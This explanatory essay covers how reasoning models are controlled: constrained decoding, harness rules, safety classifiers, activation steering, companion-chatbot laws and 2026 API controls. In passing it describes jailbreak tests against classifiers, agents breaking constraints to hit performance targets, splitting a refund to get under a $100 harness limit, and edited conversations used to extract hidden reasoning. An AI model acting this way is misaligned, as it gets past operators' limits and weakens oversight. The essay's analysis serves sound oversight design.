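It would help if models could recognise text that they hadn't written. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this ability prefill awareness and explains why it is hard to measure. If a model refuses to continue a transcript in which it appears to want to take over the world, that is weak evidence that it has noticed the inserted text, because it may simply be refusing harmful content.

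Steering is a more serious problem for the record because it adds no words that anyone could mark. When He and colleagues suppressed 25 of the reasoning features in Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while its average response grew slightly, from 421 to 479 tokens. A reader might notice the bad arithmetic but could not tell that someone had interfered with the model without a log kept by whoever ran it.

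The objection also assumes that unaltered reasoning is a good record, and altering it is one of the few ways to test that. If a model gave the same answer however its reasoning was altered, the answer might not depend on that text at all. In the paraphrasing result, changing only the wording made the models less accurate, which is evidence that the text does matter. Recovery from a wrong step is harder to interpret. In the examples that von Recum and colleagues print, the model states the error and corrects it in writing, but a model that ignored its own reasoning would also have reached the right answer.

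## Conditional actions: rules enforced by software and rules the model is told to follow

A loop that inserts a reminder whenever a model writes "wait" follows a conditional rule. Such a rule has a trigger, an action and an enforcer. In "if a payment exceeds $100, ask a person", the trigger is the size of the payment and the action is asking a person. The rule doesn't name its enforcer, but its reliability depends mostly on who or what enforces it. Software that handles the payment can compare the amount with $100 and get the same result every time. A model given the rule in its instructions has to recognise the situation, apply the rule and then act on it.

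Four components commonly enforce conditional rules: the decoding loop, the harness, the provider's classifiers and the model itself. The decoding loop can react only to tokens. The harness can also check tool calls, databases and the clock. Classifiers and the model can respond to the meaning of a conversation, but they make mistakes.

### Rules in the decoding loop

The loop can control the form of an output by blocking tokens, just as it can block the end-of-thinking marker. This is called constrained decoding. The operator supplies a grammar, a formal description of the permitted outputs. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar and blocks all the others. If $m_i$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probabilities are

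$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}.$$

Suppose a shop's chatbot has to report each refund decision in JSON, and the grammar permits only two forms: `{"refund": false}` and `{"refund": true, "reason": "..."}`. The model has written `{"refund":` and these are the invented probabilities for what comes next:

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
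| `"maybe"` | 0.45 | No | 0 |
| `true` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `I` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| `false` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |

If the loop picks `true`, the grammar next permits only a comma and the "reason" field, and if it picks `false`, only the closing bracket. The loop therefore enforces the rule "if you grant a refund, give a reason" even if the model was never given the rule. It can't check whether the reason is any good, and an output cap can still cut the text off before the closing bracket.

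The mask also removed the model's most likely answer, "maybe", so the shop's software would receive `true` with no sign that the model was mostly undecided. The operator could fix this by permitting a third value, such as `"unsure"`, and sending those cases to a person.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler distortion. The mask blocks tokens that aren't permitted now, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to continue in a permitted way. Suppose the unmasked model gives `true` a probability of 0.30 and `false` a probability of 0.10, and would go on to produce valid JSON 10% of the time after `true` and 90% of the time after `false`. Among its valid outputs, `true` would have a weight of 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 and `false` a weight of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so `false` would be three times as common as `true`. Masking reverses that ratio. The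 paper proposes an algorithm that reduces this bias by sampling repeatedly and learning which openings are unlikely to lead to valid output.

### Do strict formats make answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions lowered models' accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they sometimes helped with classification. Part of the cause was the order of the output fields. In a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time it had to respond in JSON, so it gave its answer before writing any reasoning.

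In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt (2024) repeated the reasoning tests with prompts that he thought gave the structured format a fairer chance. Structured answers did as well as free text or slightly better. Kurt's company sells constrained-decoding software, so he stood to benefit from that result, but *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) later also found that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4% on similar tasks.

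Strict formats probably do little harm if the model can reason first. A reasoning model usually can if the operator applies the grammar only to the final answer. But these experiments used small or older models. A badly designed format can also still prevent the model from giving a correct answer.

Geng and colleagues also tested constrained-decoding programs on about 10,000 real JSON schemas, which describe the fields an output must contain. The best program supported about twice as many schemas as the worst. Some programs accepted a schema but enforced it too loosely, so outputs could still break it. Even when software enforces the schema, a developer should check the finished output against it. The check takes little compute and also catches outputs cut off at the cap.

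### Rules in the harness

Because the harness runs the tools that a model requests, it can check a refund before any money moves:

1. The harness reads the tool's name and details such as the customer and the amount from the model's output.
2. It compares them with its rules and with any records it needs, such as the date of purchase.
3. It runs the tool, refuses, or holds the request until a person approves it.
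4. If it refuses, it gives the model an error message in place of a result.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write rules that allow a type of action, forbid it or require approval for it. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it.

A rule enforced by software applies exactly as written, so it can miss other actions with the same effect. If the harness holds refunds above $100, a model can still refund $180 by issuing two refunds of $90. This need not be an attempt to evade the rule, since splitting the payment is a natural response to an error message about its size. The developer could instead limit each customer's daily total, but if the agent can also send store credit or run its own code against the payment system, the limit has to cover those routes too.

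Human approval can handle cases that are hard to describe in code, but it depends on someone paying attention. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But a person who approves nearly every request has less and less reason to read the next one. Developers can help keep users attentive by asking for approval only when an action could do serious harm or would be hard to undo.

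### Classifiers that stop or redirect an answer

Some triggers depend on meaning, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. Providers detect these with classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that estimate how likely a conversation is to fall into a given category. When the estimate crosses a threshold, ordinary software always carries out the action, so the errors come from the classifier.

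*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers built for Claude. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the output as the model writes it and can stop the answer midway. Anthropic tested a version on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer design that runs a check requiring little computation on every conversation and a more computationally intensive one on those that look suspicious. This design reduced the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to 0.05%.

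A classifier can also pass the conversation to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it let users whose conversations had been interrupted by classifiers continue with Sonnet 4, an older model it considered less dangerous. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would route some conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

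Outside parties don't write these rules and generally can't inspect the thresholds. A developer may learn that a classifier stopped the answer, since Anthropic's API reports a refusal as the reason for stopping, but this doesn't show how close the conversation was to the threshold or how many similar conversations passed.

### Rules the model is told to follow

Anyone who can write instructions for the model can give it a conditional rule, such as "if the customer is angry, apologise first." This is the most flexible option because the trigger and the action can be anything the model can interpret. It is also the least reliable, and benchmarks of agents that must follow written policies roughly indicate how unreliable it can be.

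*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an influential benchmark in which an agent plays a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline and another model plays the customer. The agent has a policy document and tools that change a database. A typical rule in the policy sets out which tickets the agent may cancel and under what conditions. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks.

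The team also measured consistency by running each task several times. If the agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimated chance that $k$ runs would all succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all tasks. For the shop, GPT-4o's score with $k = 8$ was below 25%. A customer-service agent meets the same situation many times, so this measure is closer to what an operator needs than a single success rate.

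However, the benchmark is an imperfect test of whether an agent follows rules. An agent can fail because it misread the customer's request, without breaking any rule. It can also break a rule and pass, for example by skipping a required confirmation but leaving the database in the right state.

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests instructions more directly. It uses 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications. They average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each, and some constraints apply only under a stated condition. The best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly. This scoring is harsh because missing one constraint fails the whole instruction, so the figure isn't a compliance rate for a single rule. The models tested are more than a year old, and current ones probably do better.

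A rule may also conflict with the model's task. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios where breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint would help them hit a performance target. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4% across the models, with nine of the 12 between 30% and 50%. The scenarios were designed to create pressure, so the rates would be much lower in routine work. The range still matters to developers because a rule that is fairly safe with one model could be nearly useless with another.

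These results make it hard to give a general rate at which models follow the rules they are told to follow. The rate depends on the model, the number of other rules and whether the rule interferes with the task, so a developer has to measure it for the specific rule.

### Conditional activation steering

A host of an open-weight model can instead implement a conditional rule by changing the model's activations. Ordinary activation steering applies the same vector in every conversation, so a vector that makes the model refuse harmful requests will also make it refuse many harmless ones.

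Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a trigger in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. They used two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ comes from the difference between hidden states when a model refuses and when it complies. The condition vector $c$ comes from the difference between hidden states for two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless. As the model processes a prompt, the software measures how closely the hidden state $h$ lines up with $c$, and steers only if the match is close enough:

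$$h \leftarrow h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha\,v.$$

Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The function $f$ is 1 when the similarity is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

In a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, the condition vector is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. If a prompt's hidden state is (3, 4), its projection onto the condition vector is (3, 0). The cosine similarity between the hidden state and its projection is 3/5 = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the software adds the refusal vector. If the hidden state is (1, 4), the similarity is $1/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.24, which is below the threshold, so the model answers normally.

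The team tested this on several open-weight models. Unconditional steering led to refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while conditional steering sharply increased refusals of harmful prompts and left harmless ones mostly unaffected. The team could also combine conditions, so that a model refused prompts on either of two topics, or reverse a condition, so that it refused every prompt outside one topic.

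A user can't remove a rule of this kind by arguing with the model, but the rule's trigger is a learned estimate, which makes it more like a classifier than a spending limit. The operator has to search for the layer and threshold that best separate the example prompts, and a prompt unlike those examples may be misclassified.

### A refund rule that triggers 10,000 times

Suppose a shop doesn't give refunds more than 30 days after purchase, and 10,000 customers ask for a late refund over a year. A model that follows the rule 98% of the time would break it 200 times. If the shop added a separate check that catches 95% of breaches, 10 would get through.

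In general, if a rule triggers $N$ times, the model complies with probability $q$ and the check catches a share $d$ of breaches, the expected number left is

$$N(1-q)(1-d).$$

The calculation assumes that the check catches the same share of the model's breaches as of the breaches used to measure $d$. That may be false if the check is another language model. Suppose half of the 200 breaches happen because the model misreads receipts that put the day before the month. If the check misreads those receipts too, it misses all 100 of those breaches and 5 of the other 100. The shop is left with 105 breaches, about ten times as many as it expected.

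An operator can look for this by measuring $d$ on breaches that the model actually made, since breaches invented for a test may be easier to catch. Using a check that works differently also helps. For this rule, the best check needs no model, because the harness can look up the purchase date in the shop's database and refuse to run the refund tool after 30 days. If the date is correct and the tool is the only way to issue a refund, no late refund gets through, however often the model tries.

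Even when the harness enforces a rule, the model's compliance affects the customer. A model that promises a refund the harness then blocks has misled the customer, although the shop has kept its money.

### When the trigger is a judgement

The rule "if the user seems distressed, suggest a crisis line" depends on a condition that no database records. The harness can search for particular words, but that would miss a user who writes "it won't matter after Friday" and flag one who is writing a crime novel.

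A second model can help, but its mistakes are likely to overlap with the first model's. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose 300 of those are explicit and 200 implicit, and the first model responds properly to 98% of the explicit messages and 60% of the implicit ones. It misses 6 explicit messages and 80 implicit ones. If a second model catches 95% of the missed explicit messages but only 20% of the missed implicit ones, about 64 remain. An operator that had measured the second model only on explicit messages, and assumed it would catch 95% of both kinds, would have expected about four.

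If the check also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500 messages, it raises almost 10,000 false alarms, about 20 times the number of real cases. A lower threshold would catch more of the indirect messages but raise more false alarms.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the action. Showing a crisis line number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so an operator can set a low threshold. Calling a relative by mistake is a serious intrusion, so that action should require stronger evidence. It therefore makes sense to have several rules with different thresholds instead of one trigger for everything.

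The operator also can't measure compliance exactly, because people disagree about the right answer. OpenAI had clinicians grade its models' responses to difficult conversations, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. An updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of a set of hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%, by the company's own automated measure. That is a substantial improvement, but when graders disagree this much, a difference of a few points could come from the grading.

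Models can follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI later reported that the updated model was over 95% reliable in long conversations. An evaluator who tests only single messages would miss this kind of failure.

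### Rules that law imposes on companion chatbots

California, New York and China now require providers of companion chatbots to implement conditional rules. These laws combine triggers that software can detect exactly, such as three hours of use, with triggers that require judgement, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts.

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose chatbot could well fall under this definition, since it depends on what the system can do, regardless of how the company markets it. China's narrower definition covers services that imitate a person's character and style to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes question-answering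 services and work assistants that don't provide such interaction.

| | California, SB 243 | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder during long use | At least every three hours, for known minors: take a break, and this is an AI | At least every three hours, for all users: this is not a human | After every two hours of continuous use, for all users: watch the time |
| Signs of suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to crisis services | Refer the user to crisis services | Intervene with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
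| Human takes over the conversation | Not required | Not required | In the draft, but not in the final text |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured people, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Attorney General, up to $15,000 a day | Warnings, suspension and fines of up to 200,000 yuan |

**Reminders.** The harness can enforce reminders with a timer, and any user can check them by keeping a conversation going long enough. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) also requires a reminder at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day. New York's reminder tells users that they aren't talking to a human, but doesn't suggest a break. SB 243 applies to "continuing" interactions but doesn't say how long a pause ends one, so two operators' timers could count the same evening differently.

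The trigger for California's reminder is also less certain, because operators have to give the reminder only if they know the user is a minor.

China's final measures require a reminder for every user after each two hours of continuous use, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead describes the reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. In the translation, those users get a different notice, which tells them that the content comes from an AI.

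The Chinese measures also require providers to give users an easy way to leave. If a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not keep the conversation going to delay them. Software can recognise a button press or an agreed keyword exactly, but deciding whether "I should get some sleep" is a request to leave again takes judgement.

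California and New York both make a crisis-referral protocol a condition of operating a chatbot. In California, the operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include a referral if a user expresses such thoughts. New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect these expressions and a referral "upon detection".

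The difference in wording could matter when a system misses an indirect message. New York's text requires no referral until the system detects something, so the dispute would be over whether the operator's efforts were reasonable. California's trigger is the user's expression itself, which seems stricter. But the California law's main duty is to maintain the protocol, and it isn't obvious that a single miss would break the law.

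From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators in California to report each year how many referrals they made, and the state will publish data from the reports. The data will show that the rule is in use, but not how well it works. If an operator reports 1,000 referrals, the number of users who needed one could be 1,010 or 5,000. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, which could help, but they don't have to report an estimate of missed cases.

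China's measures match the action to the severity of the trigger. If a user shows extreme emotion, the system must generate calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening state or is facing a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must request at registration. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write that providers make this contact when necessary, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the translated text. They argue that the rule gives providers a minimum duty to recognise and respond to risk, instead of treating the chatbot as a passive tool.

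China's December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI interaction services required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, and required safety assessments to cover these takeovers (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025). The measures that took effect on 15 July 2026 dropped both requirements. Providers can still intervene this way, but they don't have to.

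Cost may have been one reason. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a staff member spent half an hour with each person, the work would take 600,000 hours a week, or 15,000 full-time staff. Most companion services are far smaller, and the draft's trigger may have been narrower, but any provider would have needed trained people available at all hours.

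In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's duties towards known minors with a broader law, SB 1119. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, SB 1119 takes effect in January 2027, but most of its requirements don't apply until that July. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the law.

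Because users' ages are uncertain, SB 1119 requires operators either to determine them by specified methods or to give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that chooses the second option applies the protections unconditionally, so it doesn't have to determine users' ages.

In addition to reminders, the new law by default limits children to one hour at a time and two hours a day with a companion chatbot. Only a parent can change these limits, through a linked account. A limit in the harness ends the session regardless of what the child or the model says next, whereas a child can ignore a reminder to take a break.

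Other parts of SB 1119 concern what the model says and are much harder to enforce. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively for the context, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support or discouraging breaks. A grammar can't define excessive flattery, so operators will have to rely on training, instructions and classifiers. The "reasonable measures" standard allows for some violations. Independent auditors will examine these systems every two years, but the first audit of an existing chatbot isn't due until January 2029.

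## What each outside party can change in current products

Most of the experiments above used open-weight models because the researchers needed access to the decoding loop. A developer using a closed model has only the controls its provider offers, and providers withdrew several of these during 2026. The table covers one recent model from each of three companies as of November 2026. The three middle columns show what a developer can do through the API, and the last column shows what a host can do with an open-weight model.

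| Technique | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effort level | Yes | Yes | Low, medium or high | If the model has levels |
| Reasoning off | Rejected | Rejected | No off setting | Yes |
| Exact reasoning budget | Rejected | Not offered | Only on Gemini 2.5, as a "soft limit" | Yes |
| Forced continuation | No | No | No | Yes |
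| Prefill | Rejected | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed (rejected on Gemini 3.6 Flash) | Yes |
| Forced tool call | Rejected | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Rejected unless left at the default | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed (ignored on Gemini 3.6 Flash) | Yes |
| Reading the reasoning | Summary or nothing | Summary or nothing | Summary or nothing | Full text |
| Editing the reasoning | No | No | No | Yes |

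The entries mostly follow the developer documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. "Rejected" means the API returns an error. A developer can test an unconfirmed entry by sending a request, though the request may succeed without the setting having any effect.

Chat users get simplified versions of a few of these controls. Evaluators have the same access as developers unless the provider agrees to more. Regulators and web page authors have none of these controls.

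Two of the rows, forced tool calls and sampling settings, are new here. A forced tool call makes the model begin its response with a request for a tool, such as a database search, even if it would not otherwise have used one. Sampling settings control how the loop picks each token. They include temperature, top-k and top-p. Top-k restricts the choice to the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

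Sampling settings can also affect how long a model reasons. In the earlier example of the 12 pens, the end-of-thinking marker had a probability of 0.70, "Wait" had 0.20 and "So" had 0.10. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the marker's probability to 0.91, making the model more likely to stop on its wrong answer. A top-p of 0.85 would rule out "So" but leave "Wait" possible.

### How Claude's controls disappeared

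Anthropic removed these controls over several releases. The Opus line, one of its larger model families, makes the order clear:

| Model | Exact budget | Reasoning off | Prefill | Own choice of temperature | Forced tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes | With reasoning off | With reasoning off | With reasoning off |
| Opus 4.6 | Yes, but deprecated | Yes | No | With reasoning off | Yes, except with a budget |
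| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 5 | No | At high effort or below | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | No | No | No | No | No |

Staying on an older model preserves some of these settings, but not indefinitely. Starting with the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026, a request that includes a temperature, top-p or top-k value returns an error on every model, even if the value is the default.

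Developers have kept more control over smaller models. They can still force Claude Haiku 5.5 to call tools, and they can turn off its reasoning when effort is set to high or below. Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls in between. It rejects the ordinary off setting, but another setting turns off reasoning before the answer and still lets the model write short progress notes between tool calls.

Some uses have good substitutes. A developer who used to prefill an opening bracket to get JSON can ask for structured output instead, which constrains the format. A developer who used to force a tool call can leave the choice to the model, say in the prompt when to use the tool, and have the API enforce the format of any call. But the model may still not call the tool, so the developer no longer has a guarantee. Structured output also doesn't help someone who wants the model to continue a half-written paragraph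 from an exact point.

Anthropic provides no equivalent for the exact budget. Its guide to extended thinking still recommends budgets for work that needs predictable latency or precise control over the cost of reasoning, but only older models accept them. On Opus 5.5, the output cap is the only hard limit on spending. The developer can't turn the reasoning off, so a low cap may leave no room for an answer. As a rough indication of how much room to leave, OpenAI suggests that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting with its own reasoning models.

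### Errors, silent changes and softer limits

*Gemini 3.6 Flash Migration* (Jacey, 2026) lists five changes in Google's July 2026 release of Gemini 3.6 Flash that can affect existing requests. Four return an error. The fifth is that the API accepts temperature, top-p and top-k values but ignores them. A program that sets the temperature to zero to get stable output would therefore keep running without the setting it relies on, and the developer would get no error showing that the setting is gone. The developer Schmalbach gives the same account in a blog post, also based on Google's migration guide.

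Google's reasoning budget has become less exact too. In March 2026 Google Cloud described the budget on Gemini 2.5 models as an upper limit on reasoning tokens. By November, Google described it in its documentation as a soft limit, much as Anthropic had changed its description from a maximum to a target. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a developer can set the budget between 128 and 32,768 tokens. If they don't set one, the model chooses its own, up to 8,192. LangChain, a widely used library for building on language models, lists the budget as deprecated for Gemini 3 and later.

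Gemini 3 and later models use named thinking levels instead. Google warns that setting a level doesn't guarantee any thinking, and that applications must be able to handle responses without it. Developers can't reliably turn thinking off either. The lowest level, "minimal", is meant to keep reasoning tokens to a minimum, and Gemini 4 models don't support it. Gemini 3 Pro Image allows only one thinking level, "high".

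Documentation doesn't always match what an API accepts. A user reported in *OpenAI-compat API rejects reasoning_effort="minimal" for Gemini 3 Flash* that one of Google's interfaces rejected an effort level that its documentation listed as supported. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by letting a developer's program check through the API, before sending a request, whether a given Claude model allows reasoning to be turned off.

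OpenAI never offered developers an exact reasoning budget, so it had less to withdraw. The main option developers have lost is the "none" effort level. The GPT-5.6 models still accept it, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models reject it.

New controls include a "pro" mode that developers can choose on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, separately from the effort level. It does more work on a question before returning a single answer, and the developer pays for all of that work. GPT-5.6 also has a verbosity setting that adjusts how detailed the answer is, so a developer can ask for a lot of reasoning and a short reply. On GPT-6 and later models, developers can change the effort level between responses without making the server process the earlier conversation again. With all of these controls, the model still determines the number of reasoning tokens.

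### Reasoning that developers carry but can't read

When a conversation continues over several requests, the model may need its earlier reasoning. If it has asked for a weather report, for example, it should know why when the report arrives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all solve this by giving the developer an encrypted copy. On Claude, it works like this:

1. Claude reasons and requests a tool. The API returns a "thinking block" that contains the encrypted reasoning and, if the developer asked for one, a readable summary.
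2. The developer's software runs the tool and sends the result back, together with the conversation so far and the unchanged block.
3. Anthropic's server checks that Claude generated the block, decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt.
4. Claude continues from there.

Editing the readable part has no effect. If a developer adds text to the thinking field of a block whose summary Anthropic left out, the API ignores the text and uses the encrypted original. This rules out the insertions described earlier, such as the reminder not to use commas. The developer could still put that reminder in the prompt, where the model can weigh it against everything else.

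A different model writes the summary, and the developer pays for the full reasoning, not for the shorter summary. In October 2025, Anthropic told developers to contact its sales team in the rare cases where they needed Claude 4's full reasoning. Its documentation of November 2026 says that no display setting returns the raw text, and a developer who asks the model to include its reasoning in the answer may get a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI also returns only summaries, and developers may have to verify their organisation to get them from its latest models. Google says that Agent Studio, its web tool for trying out models, displays "the full thinking process", but the same page describes the contents of the panel as a summary.

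Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching, such as "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call." When a developer requests summaries, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the summarised reasoning, with nothing to tell them apart. A reader could easily mistake an update for part of the model's reasoning.

In the second half of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI also began to tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it. *Preserved thinking* explains that Anthropic did this because a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted reasoning block, send everything back, and get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's API now checks that the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote the block. If they differ, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen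 to have the affected blocks removed, in which case Claude answers without that reasoning.

This applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. Two developers who send the same edited conversation to Opus 5.5 can therefore get different results, depending on when they signed up.

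From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes reasoning if a developer inserts or edits anything before it. Deleting a whole earlier item doesn't trigger the removal by itself. OpenAI also removes reasoning when a developer switches the conversation to a less capable model. If the developer switches to a more capable model in the same family, OpenAI keeps the reasoning if the other checks pass. Anthropic has similar restrictions. Opus 5.5's reasoning carries over to the more capable Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own API, but Fable 5.1's doesn't carry over to Opus 5.5.

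These removals are easier to verify than most settings because both companies can list in the response what they dropped and why. Anthropic gives the position of each dropped block and the reason, such as a change to the earlier conversation or a switch to a model that can't read the block. The developer learns which reasoning the model didn't have, but not what that reasoning contained.

### What chat users can change

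Chat app users have the fewest settings. They can't choose a temperature, set an output cap or add a prefill. The effort slider in ChatGPT is a request to the model, like the effort level a developer sets. Anthropic says its own apps handle thinking blocks automatically, so users don't have to do anything for the new checks.

A stop button is the only binding control that nearly every chat app offers. It works like an output cap that the user applies by hand, so someone who presses it during the reasoning will usually get no answer. The user can see that the text has stopped but can't tell whether the provider's server stopped generating at the same time.

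Some apps also let users add information while the model is working. OpenAI's mid-turn steering feature lets developers send a user's instructions to the model during a response. Closed models' APIs didn't allow this when Wu and colleagues studied interruptions in 2025. The model may not follow a correction, and the open-weight models in that study often treated corrections that arrived late as doubtful. But users can check whether a correction worked more easily than they can check an effort level. For example, someone who adds "the meeting is on Tuesday, not Monday" can see whether the finished schedule has the right day.

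Response time is harder to interpret. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 may pause for several seconds mid-response while classifiers check it for dangerous cyber or biology content. A user who asks the model to think harder and then sees a pause can't tell whether the model is reasoning or waiting for a check.

### What a host of an open-weight model can do

A host can do everything in the first table. For instance, it can set an exact reasoning budget with budget forcing. It can also force a tool call by starting the model's turn with the opening of the call and constraining the rest with a grammar.

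Developers who don't want to run a model themselves can rent one from a hosting company, but they can change only the settings that company exposes. EmpirioLabs' *Gemma 4 26B-A4B API* offers a fairly wide range of settings. Customers can set the temperature from 0 to 2, choose top-p, add stop sequences, turn reasoning off and set a reasoning budget in tokens. The service's effort levels correspond to bounded reasoning budgets. Gemma is Google's open-weight model family, so developers can set the temperature for a Google model on another company's servers, while Google's own API ignores that setting for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

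Even on a host's own machine, though, the switch that turns reasoning off can fail. The switch often only passes a value to the template that builds the prompt. If a model's template doesn't use that value, the prompt stays the same, the model reasons as usual, and the software may not report an error. Some models have no off setting. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, has only low, medium and high effort levels.

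The host can check this by comparing the finished prompts printed with the switch on and off. If they are identical, the host can insert an empty reasoning block instead, which doesn't depend on the template. The model may still reason in its answer, though. Google warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers can contain what looks like reasoning after a developer turns thinking off.

The main drawback of this control is that the host can't use closed models, because their providers don't release the parameters. A developer currently can't get both Opus 5.5's abilities and an exact reasoning budget.

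### Why providers narrowed the controls

The companies explain only some of these changes. They are clearest about hiding and binding the reasoning, which they say protects against distillation (training one model on another's output). Anthropic says that unauthorised distillers use thousands of fake accounts, and that models trained this way can gain dangerous capabilities without the safeguards Anthropic built for Claude. OpenAI also says it removes reasoning to guard against distillation.

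The worry is reasonable. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples of a Gemini model's reasoning to train s1-32B, so even a small leak could help a competitor. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects the provider's business, whether or not it also improves safety. The provider probably has both motives, and an outside party can't tell how much each one counts.

The reasons for the other changes have to be inferred. The most likely reason for the change to exact budgets is that providers think the model is better at deciding how much reasoning a question needs. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder about complex ones, and Anthropic describes its replacement for budgets in similar terms. A fixed budget interferes with that adjustment.

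Anthropic's warnings suggest that newer models work less well with reasoning turned off. With thinking disabled, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text instead of making the call, or includes internal formatting tags in its answer. Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also asked for JSON. A provider that sees such errors might well prefer to remove the option to turn reasoning off.

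That would also help explain why some newer models reject forced tool calls. On models that accept them, the response starts with the tool call, without any reasoning first, so forcing a call is a way to skip the reasoning. In the latest generation, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject both the off setting and forced calls, while Haiku 5.5 accepts both. The older Claude Fable 5 is an exception, since it rejects the off setting but accepts forced calls. Anthropic may have decided to block this second way of skipping reasoning only later.

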